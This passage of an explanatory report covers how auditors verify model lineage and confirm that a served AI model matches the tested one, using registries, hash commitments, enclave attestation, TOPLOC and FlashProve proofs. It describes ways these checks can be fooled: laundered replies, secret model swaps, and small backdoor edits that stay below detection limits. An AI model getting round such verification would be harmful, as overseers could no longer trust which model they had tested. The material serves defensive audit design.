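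A model can inherit flaws from another model even when their weight fingerprints don't match. *R1dacted* (2025) reports that the political censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model can pass to other models through distillation, although imperfectly. A distilled student may share no weights with its teacher.

### European rules on modified models

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, so a company that modifies somebody else's model needs to know whether it has become a provider itself. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, the company becomes a provider if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it used more than a third of the original model's training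 compute.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a fixed value instead. That value is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it is not.

If only a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Kimi, as Cursor's vice-president said, Cursor used about three times as much compute as the original training run, or nine times the threshold. Most of the changes described above fall far below that threshold. Quantizing a model or removing its refusals by editing its weights involves little or no training. The compute rule determines who has legal duties as a provider. It was not designed to show whether a safety test is still valid, and an auditor should not use it for that.

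The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also published in July 2025, is more relevant to the auditor's problem. Providers can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security allows them to do less work on a new model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". For example, they may not need independent outside evaluators for the risk in question.

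The reference model must normally have had the full risk assessment, and the company must know enough about how it works and about its safeguards. The company then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities, and it must have no known difference from the reference that is likely to increase the risk.

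Under this approach, similar weights are neither necessary nor sufficient for a safety test result to carry over. A fingerprint can help a company identify what has changed, but it still has to test the new model. Testing only the model's abilities would not be enough, because a quantized model can keep the same abilities but refuse far fewer requests. The last condition would require the company to check for this loss of safeguards.

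### What a registry should record and when to test again

A registry entry is most useful if it lets a later auditor reconstruct what was tested and repeat the tests. It should contain:

- **Identity:** a SHA-256 hash of every tensor, the configuration and tokenizer files, and any fingerprints, with the exact method and version used to compute them.
- **Lineage:** each known parent, what the developer did to it, and the evidence for the connection.
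- **System:** the number format, software, system prompt, filters, cache settings and attached components.
- **Tests:** the prompts, the reply to each one, the judge, the sampling settings, the length limit and the date, for both harmful and harmless requests.
- **Known flaws:** each flaw found in the model or a relative, and whether anyone has confirmed it, ruled it out or not yet looked for it in this model.

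For the lineage field, a registry could use Cisco's vocabulary of nine kinds of derivation, from reformatting to merging. Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence: developer documentation that names the parent, a comparison of the checkpoints, and authoritative analysis by a third party. In doubtful cases, it labels two models as independent, because a false claim of descent could lead to an unfair accusation. This rule is sensible for licensing disputes but poor for safety. The registry should mark such cases as "possibly related" so that a search for inherited flaws still includes them.

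The next table suggests what an auditor should do after different changes.

| Change | What the old record is still good for | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New file name or format, all tensors identical | The full result, if the system is also the same | That the software loads the model correctly |
| 8-bit quantization | An estimate of overall rates | A short comparison with the original |
| Quantization to 4 bits or fewer | A list of known flaws to look for | Refusal of harmful and harmless requests |
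| Fine-tuning, merging or pruning | A list of known flaws to look for | All the safety tests |
| New component, adapter or type of input | Results for the separate parts | The complete model, with every type of input |
| New system prompt, filter or cache setting | Identity and lineage | Everything the setting could affect |
| A few tensors differ without explanation | Evidence of where the model came from | Nothing until somebody explains the difference |
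| New attack or flaw found in a relative | Earlier results on other risks | That attack or flaw, in every descendant |

The last row requires continued monitoring after release. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to watch for new variants of a model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new ways of misusing it and newly reported weaknesses.

If the original model is available, an auditor can save effort by giving both models the same prompts and looking only at those where the verdicts differ. In Kaya's test of Llama 3.2 3B, the original alone complied with 54 of the 400 prompts, and the 4-bit version alone complied with 13. The change in the compliance rate is therefore:

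(13 − 54) / 400 = −10.3 percentage points

If quantization had no overall effect, each of these 67 differences would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of so uneven a split is below one in a million. The margin of error is approximately:

2 × √(13 + 54) / 400 = 4.1 percentage points

With 400 prompts, the auditor can easily detect a 10-point change but could miss a 3-point one. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts, or 1,600.

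## Confirming that the model examined is the model in use

An auditor can fingerprint only the files a company hands over, but customers get replies from whatever model the company's server is running. The insurance company might give the auditor one set of weights and run another, by mistake or on purpose. Help Net Security points out that a substitute model can also write competently, so the replies would not reveal the swap.

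Providers can save money by changing what they run. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the main ways to do so: a smaller model, coarser quantization, skipped layers, a shortened context, a cheaper system prompt, or a stored reply to a similar request. Customers can't detect any of these changes from the output text if the provider makes them only occasionally. An engineer might also make a change in good faith, such as compressing the KV cache on a busy day, without knowing that heavy compression can make a model refuse far fewer harmful requests.

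### Evaluators who tested a different version

Tested and released models can differ before anybody starts a server, because outside evaluators often get access while the developer is still training.

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the evaluators never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problem solving. Readers therefore knew the released model was more capable than the tested one, but not by how much.

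In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it came second. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

METR also tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the newsletter *Anthropic Eliminated Claude's Blackmail Behavior*. At an 80% success rate, the snapshot could complete tasks more than twice as long as those the next best model could. A reader can't tell from the word "early" how much training followed or whether it affected the result.

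The United States now has a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Companies can give the government access up to 30 days before release, and OpenAI has submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. If a company changed its model during those 30 days, outsiders would have no record of the tested version to compare with the released one.

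### Publishing a commitment to the weights

A published commitment would solve part of this problem. The developer hashes the weights that the evaluator is testing, and the evaluator includes the hash in its report. At release, the developer publishes the hash of the final weights. If the two hashes match, the evaluator tested the released weights; otherwise, the developer has to explain what changed.

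Hashing the weights takes almost no effort, and if the developer changes them afterwards, the hash will no longer match. But an evaluator who used the model only through an online service has to trust the developer's claim that the hash belongs to the model behind that service.

A hash of private weights can also reveal more than the developer intends. If a company publishes a separate hash for each tensor, anyone can compare the list with the hashes of open models and discover unchanged parts. This is useful to an auditor, but a company may want to keep it private. It can then add a long random number r to the hash:

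commitment = H(r ‖ weights)

Outsiders can't test their guesses without r, and the company can later reveal r and the weights to an auditor.

A commitment does not show that anybody is using the committed weights. A company could commit to a carefully tested model and serve a cheaper one. The remaining methods are meant to connect the commitment to a running server.

### Hardware that reports what it loaded

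Attestation uses a secure area of a processor, called an enclave, which even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip contains a private key that its manufacturer can vouch for. When a program starts in the enclave, the chip computes a hash of the program, called a measurement, and signs it.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how this works in the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE. A model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the decryption key to a program called a key broker. Then:

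1. The server asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will use only once.
2. The server's chips sign a report that contains the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a fresh encryption key.
3. The broker checks the signatures, whether the manufacturer has withdrawn any of the certificates, and whether the challenge is the current one.
4. If everything matches the owner's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it.

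An auditor could adapt these steps to check which model customers are using. The program in the enclave would hash the weights as it loads them and add the hash to the report. This works only if the auditor has read the program and confirmed that it does this, because the chip's measurement identifies the program but doesn't show what it does. Customers would also have to encrypt their requests with the key in the report. Otherwise the company could keep one server running the examined model for inspections and send its customers to another.

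With attestation, the server runs the model at close to its normal speed because it doesn't have to prove each calculation. Companies already use attestation in commercial services. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Google's Private AI Compute gives a server its credentials only after comparing the server's report with "internal reference values". This protects Google's own system, but outsiders would need those values and the programs behind them to do the same check. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a scheme that uses a small security chip to measure what a server runs.

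Enclaves can also host the safety test. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a "verifiable clean room" in which the auditor supplies the test questions and the software to run them, and the developer supplies the weights. Both agree on the program in advance. The auditor receives only the results, so neither side sees the other's secrets. Attestable Audits, an academic prototype from 2025, ran safety benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside an enclave so that customers could later check that they were using the audited model. If the reports from the test and the live server contain the same hash of the weights, the auditor has good evidence, though not proof, that the model tested is the one in use.

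All of this depends on the hardware. Song notes that the auditor has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and trust that nobody can extract secrets by observing the chip from outside. As with signed files, a stolen key produces valid signatures, and Help Net Security reports that physical attacks on such chips are well documented. Physical attacks are a particular concern because the company under audit often has the machines in its own building. A cloud provider with no interest in the result would be a safer host.

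Auditors should also check what a demonstration covers. OPAQUE says it ran its exchange on a real NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. But its public demonstration uses made-up hardware reports, and none of its 91 public tests checks the GPU's signatures.

### Rerunning requests and comparing activations

An auditor who has the weights can check a server by rerunning some of its requests, which requires no special hardware. Comparing only the replies is unreliable, since they are usually partly random. Comparing the activations gives much more information, but exact hashes of them would not match even for an honest provider.

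Rounding can make a model's activations differ slightly between chips, or even with the number of simultaneous requests, because both can change the order in which the model adds its numbers. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Then (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, replaces the exact hash with a locality-sensitive one. For every 32 tokens, the provider's software takes the last layer's activations and keeps the 128 values furthest from zero. It then finds a polynomial that gives each of these values at its position, and stores the coefficients. The coefficients take 258 bytes, whereas all of Llama 3.1 8B's last-layer activations for the same tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

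The auditor runs the prompt and the finished reply through the original model in a single pass, which can be up to 100 times as fast as generating the reply. TOPLOC then compares the provider's stored values with the auditor's. A BF16 number consists of a sign, an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a few bits that make it precise. TOPLOC counts the exponents that disagree and, where they agree, calculates the average and median difference in the remaining bits. It accepts the record if all three figures are below fixed limits.

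In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and produced no false positives, even when the two sides used different types of GPU. However, the tests covered only a few models and changes. An edit as small as the backdoors described earlier might stay within TOPLOC's limits on every request that doesn't contain the trigger.

A provider could also write the reply with a model that is cheaper to run, then run the correct model over it once to produce a valid record. Song calls this "laundering". The auditor can make it harder by also checking whether the correct model would have chosen each word. This check is easiest if the provider reveals the seed it used for its random choices.

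Song points out that TOPLOC and similar methods require the weights, the full text of the conversation and the seed. A customer of a closed model doesn't have the weights and often has only part of the text, since the system prompt is usually hidden. The insurance company's auditor could get all three, though the conversations may contain private information about claims.

The auditor does not need to rerun everything. If the company uses the wrong model for a fraction f of requests, and the auditor checks n requests at random, the chance of finding at least one wrong one is:

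1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the auditor has a 95% chance of catching a company that uses the wrong model 1% of the time. This works only if the company commits to its complete records before it learns which ones the auditor will choose. The auditor also needs a way to tell whether the records cover all the traffic. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes devices that copy the traffic on a data centre's network. Inspectors would then recheck a random sample on computers with no outside connection. They could use this to enforce a list of approved models.

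### FlashProve

Cryptographic proofs could let customers check a closed model without trusting the provider or the maker of its chips. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Here, those inputs are the model's weights, and the proof shows that the committed weights produce the reply the customer received.

The FlashProve prototype is the most detailed public attempt at this for a large model. Anthropic released it on November 2, 2026, with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of what it could expose: a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and an attacker who alters the text on its way to the user. Independent evaluators could also use it to confirm that the public is getting the model they tested.

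The provider first turns the weights into a commitment that later proofs can refer to. The server then answers requests as usual. Afterwards, a separate program called the prover runs each prompt and reply through the model again and produces a proof. Anyone with the commitment, prompt, reply and proof can check them on an ordinary processor.

The team tested FlashProve on a 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. The prover does work only for the parameters in use and needs one H100 graphics card and about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. The table combines figures from Help Net Security and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

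| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| Customer's one-off download | 6.5 MB |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Checking one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| Proving requests one at a time | 17 tokens per second |
| Proving 24 requests together | 111 tokens per second |
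| GPU time compared with ordinary software | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

The speeds count every token in the request, including the prompt. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that each proof in the main test covered 1,024 tokens of text but checked only one generated token. Checking every token of the reply did not measurably change the speed. A batch of 24 requests contains 24,576 tokens and takes about 221 seconds, while a single request takes about 59 seconds.

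The overhead is relative to the time vLLM, a common program for running language models, takes to process the same texts. Generating a reply takes more GPU time per token than processing a prompt, so the overhead is probably smaller relative to the total GPU time needed to serve a long reply.

Proving every reply would still take far too much computation for most services, but they could prove a random sample chosen by an auditor. At the speeds in the table, one H100 could prove 300 requests in about 50 minutes. The proofs would take up 5.6 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take about an hour and a half.

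Such a sample would have been impractical with earlier systems. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not published its code. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents another system for proving a language model's full calculation. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how quickly the gap between proving a calculation and running it has narrowed over the past two years.

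Customers have to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proofs. The team wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by its security theorem. The fast checker, written in C++, agreed with the reference checker on every test proof but has no such guarantee. Anthropic warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Errors in the prover matter less, because a faulty prover should produce proofs that fail the check.

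As with file hashes, customers also have to get the commitment from someone other than the service they are checking, such as an evaluator who publishes it in a test report.

### Whole-number arithmetic and real replies

FlashProve's biggest practical problem is that it proves a slightly different calculation from the one most servers run. Its proofs work with whole numbers, so the team converted the model to integer arithmetic, while servers normally use floating-point numbers such as BF16. The two versions usually agree on the most likely next token, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order.

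Even rare disagreements make an exact match unlikely over a long reply. If the versions agree on 99% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they agree on every token of a 500-token reply less than 1% of the time. Anthropic's researchers compared 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point software with the integer model, and Ticong reports that none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider that uses ordinary software would therefore fail an exact check nearly every time.

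The provider could serve the integer model instead. An auditor should then treat it as a quantized copy and test its safety separately, since rounding can change how often a model refuses. Replies would also lose their usual variety, because the exact check requires the model to always output its top-scoring token.

FlashProve also offers a looser check that allows some deviations from the top-scoring token. This check accepts more replies from honest providers, but it no longer shows how the provider generated the text. A cheap model might pass if its word choices are usually close to the committed model's. As with a fingerprint threshold, an auditor would have to measure how often known substitutes pass under the chosen limits.

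The prototype has several other restrictions:

- It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations, and only mixture-of-experts models.
- It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time taken to produce a proof could leak information about the weights.
- A proof covers only the tokens that somebody chose to check, so the rest of a reply could have another source.
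- The proof arrives after the reply. As Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out, a customer may read an altered answer before anyone detects the change.

Anthropic does not maintain the code and has not announced plans to use it in its own commercial services.

### Cheaper and more flexible checks

Song's FlashProve-Next, also published in November 2026, is a separate project that tries to prove the floating-point calculation itself. The server runs normally while added software records intermediate results. The provider commits to these records, and the proof checks randomly selected blocks of the calculation. Each block starts from its own recorded inputs, so rounding errors can't build up from one block to the next. The check also allows for the error that honest rounding can cause. In tests on five models, it rejected none of 1.85 million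 honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic. The commitment also covers the system prompt and the rule for choosing tokens, both of which can affect safety.

Random checks are good at catching large changes. If half of the calculation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss the errors is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing all the checks even once.

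With the default settings, a provider could skip or alter just under half of the calculation in every reply and still pass the check. Song chose this limit to catch providers trying to save money, since most ways of doing so affect a large part of the calculation. Quantizing the whole model, for example, produced errors in 68% of the matrix blocks.

Somebody who wants to weaken a model's refusals or add a backdoor might change only a few layers, which is well below the limit. Lowering the limit to 10% would still allow such an edit, and it would raise the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. FlashProve covers the whole calculation, so it suits a safety auditor better where its integer model is acceptable. Song's system is also slow for now, taking 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest Qwen models,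 at a weaker setting with 153 checks.

*Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, describes a method that needs less computation. The server multiplies the model's large matrices, and the customer's computer checks the results as they arrive. The server does no work beyond running the model, and the customer's computer needed at most 7 gigabytes of memory for Llama 4. The values used for the checks come from the model's weights, so the method suits open models better than closed ones.

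### Proving a fingerprint without revealing the weights

The methods above check for one exact model. An auditor might also want to know whether a model is related to a tested one when the developer won't share its weights. The developer could publish a SimHash code for the model, but the auditor would have no reason to trust it.

The zero-knowledge proof that Xu and Sheng sketch would provide one. First, software translates the whole computation, from the weights to the code, into simple arithmetic steps. The developer then runs it on the private weights and produces a proof. Anyone can check that the published code h is the correct result:

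there are weights W for which SimHash(W) = h, and the developer has them

Nobody has built this yet, but FlashProve's speed suggests that it may be practical. Computing a 256-bit code for raw weights takes 256 multiplications per weight. Running a model that uses all its layers at every step takes about one multiplication per weight for each token, so computing the code takes about as much arithmetic as processing 256 tokens, not counting generating the random planes.

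Xu and Sheng's own fingerprint would take longer to prove, because it is based on the model's refusals. They describe the calculation as close to ordinary SimHash, but the proof would also have to cover running the model on about 10,000 prompts. If prompts average 50 tokens, proving all 500,000 tokens at 110 per second would take about 76 minutes. Using 500 prompts, which gave nearly the same fingerprint in their tests, would take less than four minutes. Rounding would also be less of a problem than in FlashProve, since a similarity hash tolerates small errors.

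A valid proof would not show that the developer is serving those weights. Suppose that a company downloads a well-tested open model, computes its code honestly and publishes the proof, but runs a completely different model for its customers. Every part of the proof is true, and the auditor has learned nothing about the service. To prevent this, the proof has to refer to a published commitment C:

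the weights committed to in C have the code h

A second proof, like FlashProve's, would then have to show that the model committed to in C generated the replies sent to customers. With both proofs, an auditor could conclude that the model in use has weights similar to the tested model's.

The two proofs would not show that the model is safe, because the limits of similarity hashes described earlier still apply. The auditor would need safety test results for the exact weights in C. In principle, the developer could prove those results in the same way, by showing that the committed model produced each reply in the test.

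Xu and Sheng also suggest a simpler arrangement without cryptography, in which developers deposit their fingerprints with a trusted third party that compares them in a dispute. The third party could make mistakes or leak information. It would also see only the fingerprints developers chose to deposit, so it would need another way to find out which models their servers run.
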